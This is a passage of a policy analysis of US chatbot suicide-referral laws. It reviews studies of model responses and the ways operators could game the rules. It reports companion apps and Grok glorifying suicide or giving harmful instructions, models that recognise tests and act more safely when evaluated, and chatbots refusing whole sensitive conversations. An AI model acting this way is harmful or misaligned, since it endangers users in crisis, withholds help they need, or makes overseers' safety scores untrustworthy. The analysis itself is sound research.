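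Peart and colleagues tested this effect in June and July 2026. They worked with three mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each scenario, a user asks for everyday help over 21 messages and makes five worrying remarks. The researchers either put all five remarks in the last message or spread them through the conversation. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each scenario, which ranged from gently suggesting support to dealing with the user's safety before the task.

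| Model | Met the standard, remarks in one message | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers almost never lowered their expectations when the remarks were spread out. The results look not quite as bad if any suggestion of support counts as a pass. By that measure, GPT-5.5 still passed in 71% of the conversations with spread-out remarks.

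ChatGPT itself may do better than these figures suggest, because the researchers tested the models through the application programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use to build their own products, with no system prompt and with reasoning turned off. The grading may also have been biased, since the grader was an Anthropic model and Anthropic's models scored best. However, the first author scored 80 replies without knowing the condition and agreed closely with the grader, and the drop for GPT-5.5 and Grok is so large that grading bias is unlikely to explain it.

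Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' guidelines may explain some of the difference between models, though they say their data can't settle this. Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to volunteer information that users would want, while OpenAI's forbid the model to override what the user has asked for.

None of the remarks in the study stated a crisis, such as a plan to die, so a companion chatbot that performed as badly as GPT-5.5 would probably still comply with the referral duties in New York and California.

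In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The company reports that safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm tests improved by 39% across several conversations and by 50% within a single long one. It doesn't give the starting rates, so ChatGPT could still fail often.

### Judging how serious the risk is

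Once a system detects a possible sign of suicide risk, it has to assess how serious it is. Clinicians often do this with the questions in the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which runs from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts of suicide, to intent and a plan. The man's remark about his sister might not reach even the lowest level, and a chatbot would have to ask him what he meant to find out.

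Experts find this step hard too. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Those judgments could still have been useful, since most patients are at low risk and a large group with a low rate can account for most deaths. But a protocol that reserves help for people judged to be at high risk will miss many who die. The opposite error is also common. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

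The 2025 laws mostly avoid the problem by not asking operators to grade severity. A passing wish to be dead triggers the same referral as a plan to attempt suicide that night. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require more when signs of crisis are severe or persistent, but operators will still have to decide which cases qualify.

### The first reply

When a user openly states suicidal thoughts, current general-purpose chatbots very consistently offer a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, run in September 2026. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Almost all the referrals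 named a specific service, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

Older chatbots did worse in tests. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, cites a 2025 study in which about 48% of the chatbot apps never redirected suicidal users to emergency services. That study covered 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care (Scienceline, 2026).

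The new laws may not have caused the improvement, although New York's and California's were both in force by January 2026. The two studies tested different products in different ways, and models from four Chinese companies also referred every user in the 2026 test. Companies had been improving the models anyway. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, reports that newer versions responded significantly better than earlier ones to direct statements from simulated teenagers. To isolate a law's effect, researchers would have to test the same product before and after the law took effect, or in states with and without one, and none of the studies discussed here did so.

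Users may ask a question instead of making a statement, and models handle questions less consistently. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues put RAND's 30 clinician-rated questions about suicide to five models in March 2026, 100 times each through the API and 100 times each through the public website.

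| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers, API | Direct answers, public website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very high (6 questions) | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High (5 questions) | 80.1% | 48.4% |

The websites were much safer, presumably because companies add instructions and filters to them. A small operator that builds a companion on one of these models gets the API version and has to add its own safeguards. But the websites were not equally safe. Gemini gave 86 of the 138 direct answers to very-high-risk questions, 83 of them to a single question about firearms.

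About a quarter of the websites' direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions included no referral. It is unclear whether this would break the law. Only one of these 11 questions contains anything about the user's own state of mind, so an operator in New York could argue that the user had expressed nothing that required a referral. California's law might apply more easily, because the protocol it requires must also aim to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content.

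Even when the laws clearly require a referral, they leave the quality of the rest of the reply mostly to the operator, and clinicians don't agree on what a good reply is. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from older models. Their ratings showed poor agreement because some prioritized safety, while others prioritized keeping the person engaged or cultural context.

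### When the user says no

Suppose the man in the example eventually says that he has thought about killing himself, and the chatbot gives him the number of the 988 crisis line. He replies that he would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Nepal and colleagues studied this situation with a simulated user who declined each referral, up to ten times. They counted how many refusals it took before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help.

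The 17 chatbots had been similar until then, but they differed widely in how long they persisted after refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through 9.94 refusals on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the chatbots dropped the subject after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five available comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version gave up sooner.

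Persistence is not obviously good, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of them. Claude also returned to the referral in 76% of conversations after the user had changed the subject. Few clinicians would choose between the two models by counting referrals. But if every repetition counts in California's annual reports of referrals, Gemini would be credited with about 11 in a typical test conversation, and Claude with one before the change of subject.

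Almost none of the chatbots did what a trained person would do next. Saltz and Leibowicz describe Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), which trains ordinary people to raise the subject of suicide openly, encourage the person to get help and put them in touch with a service. Persuading someone involves finding out what is stopping them from getting help. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked about this. The chatbots that gave up soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, the opposite of QPR's aim.

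In New York and California, an operator has probably met its referral duty once its chatbot shows the user a first referral. Oregon will require an additional intervention if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, but a user who only declines the referral with "no thanks" may not trigger it.

The last option is to bring in another person, which companies have been reluctant to do. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that contacted the police about a user's self-harm or connected the user directly to a person. There is good reason to be cautious about involving the police, because some people avoid crisis lines for fear of forced hospitalisation, and members of some minorities are at higher risk of violence from officers. A gentler option is the warm handoff, in which one provider personally introduces the patient to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research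 that found it significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety, but they report that how to do this for chatbot users remains largely unsolved.

### How companion apps perform

Most of the studies so far cover general assistants, but the laws mainly target companion apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of product. The researchers work at Singapore's media regulator and at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They had an AI model play six users in crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. A second AI model checked the chatbots' replies for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging contact with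 other people.

| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
| --- | --- |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Companion apps also did far worse than the general models on crisis referrals, with coverage of 5.4% compared with 82.9%. These tests used the public products in mid-2026, after the New York and California laws had taken effect. The results don't prove a violation, because the simulated users were Singaporean and mixed in local languages, and an operator could comply with both laws while applying its US protocol only to US users.

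Some of the harm counts are open to dispute. One of the nine behaviours is taking the place of professional care, and two of the six experts who reviewed the definitions disagreed with that one. It will also count against a Character.AI character called Therapist. But the worst findings don't depend on that behaviour. In 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations where the user had a plan, the app glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave harmful instructions.

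Grok's results are a reason not to rely on detection. It fully recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations but still responded harmfully in most of them. A law that requires an operator to detect suicidal thoughts and show a hotline number would not have prevented those responses.

### Whether a referral leads to help

For a referral to prevent harm, the chatbot has to show it, the user has to contact the service, and the contact has to help. The studies above have good data on whether chatbots show referrals, but none tracked whether real users contacted a crisis service or measured whether a referral reduced self-harm or deaths.

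Research outside chatbots suggests that many people who are directed to help don't use it. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people call when a search about suicide brings up crisis-line information, and that many patients discharged from emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards doing so but, on average, have not changed behaviour. People with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

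The closest comparison is the helpline notices that search engines have shown for more than a decade, but it is imperfect because researchers can usually see only what people search for next. Yom-Tov's *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* used ten months of Bing and Google searches to examine whether the notices were correlated with later searches for prevention or for harmful information. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help seeking* used the later searches of 126,060 Bing users who had been directed to a screening tool, some versions of which included crisis referrals. Later searches don't reliably show whether people called a helpline, since people can search for help without calling or call the number in the notice without searching again.

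Public messages can increase calls to crisis lines, at least for a while. In the 30 days after a week-long suicide prevention campaign in Oregon in April 2019, the national crisis line received 2,488 calls from Oregon area codes, about 9% more than the expected 2,283, according to *Breaking the silence suicide prevention media campaign in Oregon* (2024). A chatbot's referral might work better because it reaches people during a crisis, or worse because they may have come to the chatbot to avoid talking to a person.

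A low call rate limits how much good a referral can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of users call after seeing a referral and that a call halves a person's risk. If callers and non-callers start with the same risk, the referral lowers the total risk among these users by 2.5%. An operator could double that benefit without showing more referrals by getting twice as many people to call, for instance by offering to connect them.

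The evidence on harm is mostly self-reported. In a UK survey cited by Peart and colleagues, 20% of people who used chatbots for their mental health said this had helped them avoid a potential crisis, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These answers are about chatbots as a whole, so they don't show whether referrals helped.

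A better study is possible in principle. Withholding referrals from suicidal users would be unethical, but an operator could randomly assign users to different kinds of referral, such as a phone number or an offer to connect them at once. The operator could count calls fairly easily if the crisis service cooperated, but counting deaths would be much harder. If 3.5% of high-risk users died within two years, in line with Litman's estimate, the trial would need roughly 10,000 high-risk users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in deaths. Large operators probably have enough users for this, but they would have to match accounts to death records.

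### The dispute over "evidence-based methods"

California requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law offers no guidance on what these are. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Hanson objects that the phrase has no settled meaning outside clinics. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting self-harm or suicide in those settings. The article considers automated language analysis and brief daily surveys, but both depend on what people choose to report, and researchers don't agree on which signals are most predictive.

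The Joint Commission, which accredits US healthcare organisations, requires mental health services to screen patients aged 12 or over for suicidal thoughts with a validated tool. These tools rely on a person answering questions, but a chatbot user may have written only one ambiguous sentence in a request about something else.

Hanson's objection is strongest against a duty to predict who will attempt suicide. California's law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts, which is easier. An operator could compare its classifier with clinicians' judgments and publish the error rates, much as Stamatis and colleagues did for Ash. It would be reasonable to call that evidence-based, but the statute doesn't specify that this would be enough, or how accurate the classifier must be.

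Hanson cites a chatbot that treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question, as evidence that models miss passive statements. The example matches one in a pilot study by Keskin, who gave 60 short clinical vignettes to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. The model answered that vignette with a long passage on the biology and culture of dying and offered no crisis resources. One missed vignette is weak evidence, and no one independently checked how Keskin coded the replies. The larger studies of implicit statements and scattered remarks are much better evidence that models miss passive statements.

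Hanson also argues that missed cases will make transparency reports inaccurate. This is true of any report meant to show how many users were at risk, but California's will give the number of referrals, which an operator can count accurately even if its classifier misses half the people who needed one.

### What detection means for privacy

To detect suicidal thoughts, an operator has to infer something about a user's health, often from remarks about other things. Hanson notes that Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law treat such inferences as protected health data and heavily restrict their use. One statute could therefore require an operator to make an inference that another restricts. Oregon's chatbot law increases this conflict by extending detection to intent to self-harm.

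Training better detectors raises a similar problem, because developers need real conversations. Removing names, places and dates makes people harder to identify, but it also removes context that a model could learn from. If users can withdraw consent, those at risk may be the most likely to do so, which would leave them underrepresented in the training data.

A classifier can flag an explicit message, trigger a referral and add one to a count without keeping a record of who wrote it. Recognising risk across several conversations conflicts more with privacy, because the operator has to store information about what the user said before. OpenAI reduces the privacy risk by keeping its safety summaries for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns. But the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own evaluations, so some presumably contain errors,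 and a false note that someone is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT responds to that person in later conversations. Lawmakers who want operators to catch slow-building risk will probably have to accept some storage of this kind and set rules for it. Hanson asks them to clarify when operators that try to balance safety and privacy are protected from liability.

### Whether referrals can backfire

Miers and Yeh, of the University of Akron's law school, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that rules like these could make users worse off. Many people turn to chatbots because they don't want a hotline. They may fear that the police will come, feel that their thoughts aren't serious enough, or already know about 988. If the chatbot pushes the hotline at the first mention of distress, some will feel ashamed or more hopeless and may stop talking. Miers and Yeh expect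 companies to make chatbots do this because the companies will fear liability for any conversation that someone later links to a death.

New York and California require a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but not for ordinary sadness or anxiety. Neither state requires the chatbot to end the conversation. A chatbot can ask what is wrong, listen, give a crisis line number and keep talking, which is close to the QPR (question, persuade, refer) approach that Miers and Yeh recommend.

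Miers and Yeh's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. An operator that misses a suicidal message risks a penalty or a lawsuit, while one that sends an unnecessary referral risks nothing under these laws, so a cautious operator would send too many. Cantor and colleagues found a possible example. When a user told Grok's public website that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, it refused or deflected all 100 times, but Grok gave advice every time through the API. The other four companies' websites each gave advice in at least 90 of 100 attempts. The Grok website's replies were as blunt as those Miers and Yeh predict, though its developer, xAI, may have had reasons other than legal risk.

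So far, most chatbots don't behave like that. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies to refusals. In the study by Peart and colleagues, four of the six models usually did less than the support workers' minimum when the worrying remarks were spread out.

The claim that referrals deepen distress is plausible, but it also needs better evidence. Saltz and Leibowicz say that ending a conversation with a crisis number is not necessarily adequate support. But the simulated users in these studies followed scripts or played roles, so their reactions can't show whether a real person would feel dismissed. Operators could learn more by checking how often users stop writing after different kinds of referral, although some who stop may have called the crisis line.

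One counterargument to Miers and Yeh is that a minimum response is better than none. Some people in crisis don't know that a hotline exists, and those who do can ignore the message. This argument is most convincing for companion apps, which rarely referred users in the Singapore study. It is weaker for general assistants, which already refer almost everyone who states suicidal thoughts openly. A rule that requires only a referral changes little for them, and could do harm if a company uses the hotline message in place of a better answer.

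## How companies could game each kind of rule

A company can comply with a referral duty by showing every user a hotline number, without making its chatbot any safer. It can also meet a numeric limit without reducing harm. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, best known in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975. Central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets because they tracked inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

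*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, and especially on how often that gap is extreme. Suppose an operator has a hundred ways to lower its measured harm rate. Most involve work on the model, and each of these might cut both the measured rate and the real harm by 10%. Another is to rewrite the definition of harm, which could cut the measured rate by 90% overnight without reducing real harm. An operator that considers only the measured rate will rewrite the definition.

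### Lowering the rate without reducing harm

Suppose a chatbot gives 50 harmful responses in a million messages. Five contain instructions for self-harm, 15 encourage it, and 30 overlook warning signs. An operator that counts only responses with instructions can truthfully report five. If an AI judge does the counting, the operator could get a similar result by changing the judge's prompt. On a companion app, telling the judge to ignore anything a fictional character says would exclude most of the conversation from review, because the characters do most of the talking.

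The denominator is even easier to change. Fifty harmful responses in 1 million messages is a rate of 50 per million. If harmless traffic doubles, the same 50 responses fall among about 2 million messages, and the rate drops to 25 per million without making anyone safer. An operator could attract the extra traffic by adding a recipe assistant to the app.

Counting by conversation prevents some tricks but allows others, such as splitting long conversations into short ones. Suppose an operator has 100 conversations of 40 replies each, and 20 of the conversations contain one harmful reply each. The harm rate is 20%. If the operator starts a new conversation after every ten replies, the same 20 harmful replies are spread over 400 conversations, and the operator reports a rate of 5%.

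If the limit applied only to the rate of harmful responses in at-risk conversations, the recipe assistant would not lower that rate. But the operator usually sets the threshold of the classifier that finds those conversations, and can raise it to leave out subtle cases or lower it to add harmless ones, whichever reduces the measured rate more.

An operator can also make the chatbot refuse every sensitive conversation, since a refusal contains no harmful content. If this turns away people whom a conversation would have helped, it is an example of the strong form of Goodhart's law. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law requiring "pause-and-direct" protocols for queries related to self-harm, under which the chatbot would presumably stop and direct the user to help. Depending on what happens after the pause, this could be a sensible safeguard or only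 a refusal that includes a phone number.

### Performing for the test

Offline evaluations avoid the problem of harmless traffic, but a company can prepare for them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how a benchmark score stops reflecting the ability it was meant to measure. Developers may train on public data that includes the test questions, report results selectively, or tune the model to its raters' preferences. Training on the questions can happen by accident, because published tests end up in training text.

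An operator could game a numeric limit just by running the test repeatedly and submitting only the best result. If a test has 300 at-risk conversations and a single harmful response means failure, a chatbot that responds harmfully in 1% of such conversations has about a 5% chance of passing. Over 20 independent runs, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 63%.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect emissions tests. During a test, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it scaled them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which accused the company in September 2015. Laboratory tests missed the discrepancy for years, until researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving cars fitted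 with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

A chatbot operator could copy this by sending accounts that look like a regulator's to a more careful model. It might not need to, because language models can recognise tests without being programmed to, as GPT-5.2 did when OpenAI asked it to classify transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it covers distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally, since a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell the two apart better than chance.

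Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and evidence that models which mention being evaluated often behave more safely. That research was not about users in crisis, so the effect on crisis conversations could be small. But if a model is more careful during tests, its score will overstate its safety, even if nobody at the company intended to cheat. Fraud would then be much harder to prove than it was at Volkswagen.

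### Complying with procedures on paper

Required safety procedures leave no rate to manipulate, but an operator can comply on paper while doing little for users. Most cheaply, a company in California could commission a good crisis protocol, post it on its website and leave the chatbot unchanged. That would probably be illegal, since the state's requirement to maintain a protocol presumably includes using it, but someone would have to test the chatbot or obtain internal records to find out.

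Companies could also send referrals indiscriminately. An operator could attach a hotline number to every reply to a message containing the word "die", or keep one permanently on the screen. Colorado's law may encourage this. The protocol it requires must cover user prompts "regarding" suicidal ideation or self-harm, according to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), so a student's question about *Hamlet* might call for a referral. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, warned Colorado that duplicative notices of automated decisions train consumers to ignore them, and hotline messages could well have the same problem.

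Some excess referrals are defensible, though. Douek notes that Facebook, in its 2020 white paper, was willing to accept more false positives where fast action matters, such as when users express intent to self-harm. An operator that makes too many referrals may have made the same choice. A regulator can't tell from the number of referrals alone whether the operator was cautious or lazy.

Operators can also reduce their duties by detecting less, at least in New York, where they must make referrals only for what they detect. The state's requirement of reasonable efforts limits this tactic, but courts have not yet decided how good a classifier must be.

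Companies can also avoid some duties by not finding out users' ages. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a news report from March 2026, describes a Hawaii bill under which some duties applied only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Colorado required operators to use reasonable methods to estimate age. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the state's draft rules also barred operators from relying on what users say about their own age and required a new estimate when signs pointed to a different one. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to Hawaii's wording. It told Transformer that companies might have to verify ages or collect excessive data about users' behaviour.

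### Lobbying over which products count

A company whose product falls outside the law does not need any of these tactics. Transformer found six bills, in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, structured like a law Oregon had just passed. The bills in every state but Georgia exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded popular chatbots from companies such as Meta and Google. Five of the six states had companion-chatbot laws by September 2026.

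Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. It did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in shaping the bills. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said technology lobbyists supply whole bills and use proxy groups to make support look local. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen any model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. The shared wording suggests some coordination but doesn't show who wrote the bills.

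Google's own requests in Hawaii are on record in Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). The company backed the bill, SB 3001, as a "responsibility floor" for the industry and said that it already referred users to crisis hotlines. It also asked legislators to:

- remove wording that expressly covered systems integrated into other platforms or applications
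- drop users without an account
- delete a provision that it said would let individuals sue

Google gave reasons for each request. On integrated systems, it cited Google Maps, which uses AI to help people find places, and the Google Docs tool that summarises documents. Those products hardly need a suicide protocol. But the wording also covered systems inside social media platforms, where a companion chatbot might well need one. Removing the wording wouldn't necessarily have exempted such a chatbot, but the operator could have used the change to argue that it did.

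Guests were dropped because operators could meet the bill's requirements only for logged-in users. That reasoning makes sense for parental controls but much less sense for crisis referrals, because a chatbot can reply to a suicidal message with a hotline number without knowing who wrote it.

Colorado's legislators kept revising which products their bill covered. The April 2026 House version, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), had 11 exclusions. In May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* added another for features inside other software, provided they were not designed for emotional companionship, were not conversational AI services themselves and were not part of a social media platform. This exclusion would apply to a document summariser but not to a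 companion inside a social network.

The House version excluded voice and text assistants on consumer devices from the law only if they could not "maintain" dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The committee also changed "maintain" to "encourage", so an assistant could talk about suicide at length and still be excluded, as long as it couldn't encourage such dialogue.

The House also excluded services on a "narrow and discrete topic" that could not maintain a dialogue about suicide. The privacy think tank FPF (2026) later asked the attorney general to clarify the phrase. An operator might program a chatbot for bereaved people to change the subject whenever someone mentions wanting to die, then argue that the chatbot is excluded because its topic is narrow and it cannot maintain a dialogue about suicide. If the argument succeeded, the operator would not have to provide those users with a crisis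 referral.

Industry groups reply that broad definitions include harmless products. NetChoice told Hawaii's legislators that their definition could cover customer service bots, tutoring tools and medical triage assistants, which it said posed no plausible risk of the harms at issue. NetChoice is probably right about most customer service bots, but its claim is less convincing for medical triage assistants, since people in crisis may well describe their symptoms to one.

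Small companies want responsibility to fall on someone else. In the Hawaii testimony, Aidgentic, an agency that builds AI tools for local businesses, argued that safeguards are part of the underlying model, so legislators should hold the companies that train models liable. A small operator can't guarantee a model's behaviour, but RAND got far fewer direct answers to its questions about suicide on companies' public websites than through their APIs, which suggests that safeguards outside the model also make a difference. If the law covered only the companies that train models, a business could build a companion chatbot on someone else's model and have no duty to its users under that law.

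### What a referral count can show

Once California publishes operators' annual referral counts, people will be tempted to rank services by them, but each count depends on three things that the operator's report leaves out:

referrals = at-risk conversations × share that get a referral + needless referrals

This assumes at most one referral per conversation. The table shows five invented services with the same number of users.

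| Service | At-risk conversations | Share that get a referral | Needless referrals | Reported count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many users in crisis | 20,000 | 50% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Good detection | 12,500 | 80% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Needless referrals | 2,000 | 50% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Few users in crisis | 2,000 | 50% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Poor detection | 12,500 | 8% | 0 | 1,000 |

A parent would want a service that is good at detecting at-risk users. But that service can report the same number of referrals as one that misses half of its at-risk users and sends nine out of ten referrals to people who don't need them. A service with poor detection can also report the same number as one that has few users in crisis.

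What counts as one notification is also uncertain. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, requires the operator to report the number of times it "has issued" a referral notification under the crisis-protocol section. A banner that stays on the screen for an hour could count once or once per message. Two operators could count identical conversations differently, and both could defend their method.

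To interpret the count, a reader would also need:

- the total number of conversations and of users
- an estimate of how many conversations were at-risk, based on a random sample that includes conversations the classifier did not flag
- the share of at-risk conversations in which the user received a referral
- the share of referrals that went to people who showed no sign of risk
- the number of different people who received one

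Even this would measure only how well the operator directs people to help. Assessing what else the chatbot told them would require a harm rate.

California's statute prevents operators from adding these figures to their reports. Colorado also requires a referral count, but its law lets the attorney general demand "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of safeguards, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Seyfarth reports that the attorney general used this power in the draft rules to ask for metrics on the outcomes of crisis referrals. California's count may still help the state track one service over time. If referrals fell by 80% in a year while the number of users stayed the same, the state would have a reason to ask why.

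### Countermeasures and their limits

Each tactic has a countermeasure, though none is complete.

| Tactic | Countermeasure | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowing the definition of harm | The regulator fixes the definition and the judges' instructions | New kinds of harm go uncounted until it updates them |
| Adding harmless traffic or splitting conversations | Count at-risk conversations and fix when one ends | The classifier's errors affect the total |
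| Training to a known test | Hidden questions, replaced regularly | Scores from different years are hard to compare |
| Behaving better during tests | Sample production traffic | Someone has to read private conversations |
| Detecting fewer cases | Randomly review unflagged conversations | Finding small declines takes very large samples |
| Refusing sensitive conversations | A second limit, on over-refusal | Evasive answers may still pass |
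| Sending hotline messages to everyone | Report the share of needless referrals | Reviewers will disagree about ambiguous messages |
| Writing a protocol and ignoring it | Test accounts and access to internal records | The regulator needs technical staff |
| Staying outside the legal definition | Define products by what they can do | The law will cover some harmless products |

A regulator can keep its test questions secret only until it uses them, because they have to pass through the operator's servers. An operator that notices hundreds of polished messages about suicide from a few new accounts can save them and train its chatbot on them. The regulator can use more accounts and write new questions every year, but then a better score may only mean that the questions were easier. Repeating some old questions would make scores easier to compare across years, but operators are most likely to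 have trained on those.

Paired limits, like those in China's standard, work only if the questions a chatbot must answer are similar to the ones it must refuse. If the questions it must answer are all about cooking, it can pass both tests by refusing every question that mentions death. A better pair would be a nurse's question about the warning signs of an overdose and a request for overdose instructions from someone who has just said they want to die. A chatbot would then have to understand the requests to pass. It could still give the nurse three paragraphs of warnings and almost no information, which wouldn't count as a refusal.

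Random review of unflagged conversations is good at catching serious cheating. Suppose a service receives a million messages, 500 of which are at-risk, and an honest classifier misses 50 of them. A dishonest operator raises the threshold for flagging until its classifier misses 450. In a random sample of 20,000 unflagged messages, reviewers should expect to find about one missed case at the honest service and nine at the dishonest one. At a minute per message, reviewing the sample would take one person about two months. But if the dishonest operator's classifier missed only 100, reviewers would expect to find about two cases instead of one, and chance could easily explain the difference.

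This review also protects honest companies that improve their classifiers. If an auditor estimates the number of at-risk conversations without relying on the company's classifier, the company no longer looks worse for finding more cases.

### Which failures outsiders can detect

Missing referrals are much easier to detect from outside than an excessive harm rate. The companion apps in the Singapore study referred users to crisis services so rarely that a journalist with a free account would probably notice within ten conversations. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 at-risk conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful response, and a single one would not prove that the operator had exceeded the limit. The tester would also have to pretend to be in crisis, which the model might recognise.

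Outsiders can detect some of the ways companies could game required safety procedures. They can ask a chatbot for song lyrics and see whether a hotline number appears, or compare a statute's exclusions with the products on sale. Most gaming of numeric limits happens inside the company, through the instructions for judging responses, the classifier's threshold and the choice of which test run to submit. Outsiders would need a whistleblower or a court order to see any of this.

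Companies can often game required safety procedures legally. An operator that sends a hotline message to every user, or sells a product that the statute excludes, may have broken no rule, so a regulator who notices may be unable to act. Under a numeric limit, an operator that reports a false harm rate has probably broken the law, and a regulator who finds out can penalize it. A legislature could address some of the legal gaming by requiring procedures to work reasonably well, but regulators would then need evidence about outcomes to enforce that requirement.

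Under either kind of rule, regulators need people who understand the systems. The Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs asked legislators to fund a technologist who would evaluate technical evidence and help draft subpoenas. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that relying on attorneys general alone for enforcement is a problem in many states because they may lack the staff and often have to ask for money.

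## What each kind of rule costs users and developers

Operators pay to build safeguards and to prove that those safeguards meet the law. Users are worse off when a company withdraws a product they relied on, or when a chatbot becomes too cautious to be useful. Numeric limits and process duties distribute these four burdens differently.

### Building and running safeguards

A process duty requires the same steps of every operator, including one whose chatbot already responds well. A numeric harm-rate limit would cost that operator little to meet and would be most expensive for operators whose chatbots do badly. In the Singapore tests, companion apps did far worse than general assistants, so the companion apps' makers would have had to do most of the work to meet a limit.

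Developers also face more process duties as more states write them. Legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). In an example from *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026), the developer of a chatbot designed to offer therapeutic support in Utah would have to change it for Nevada, where AI may not provide professional mental health care. Aldhalimi wants a federal minimum that states could build on. This would help users in states with no law, but developers would still face different rules wherever states added their own.

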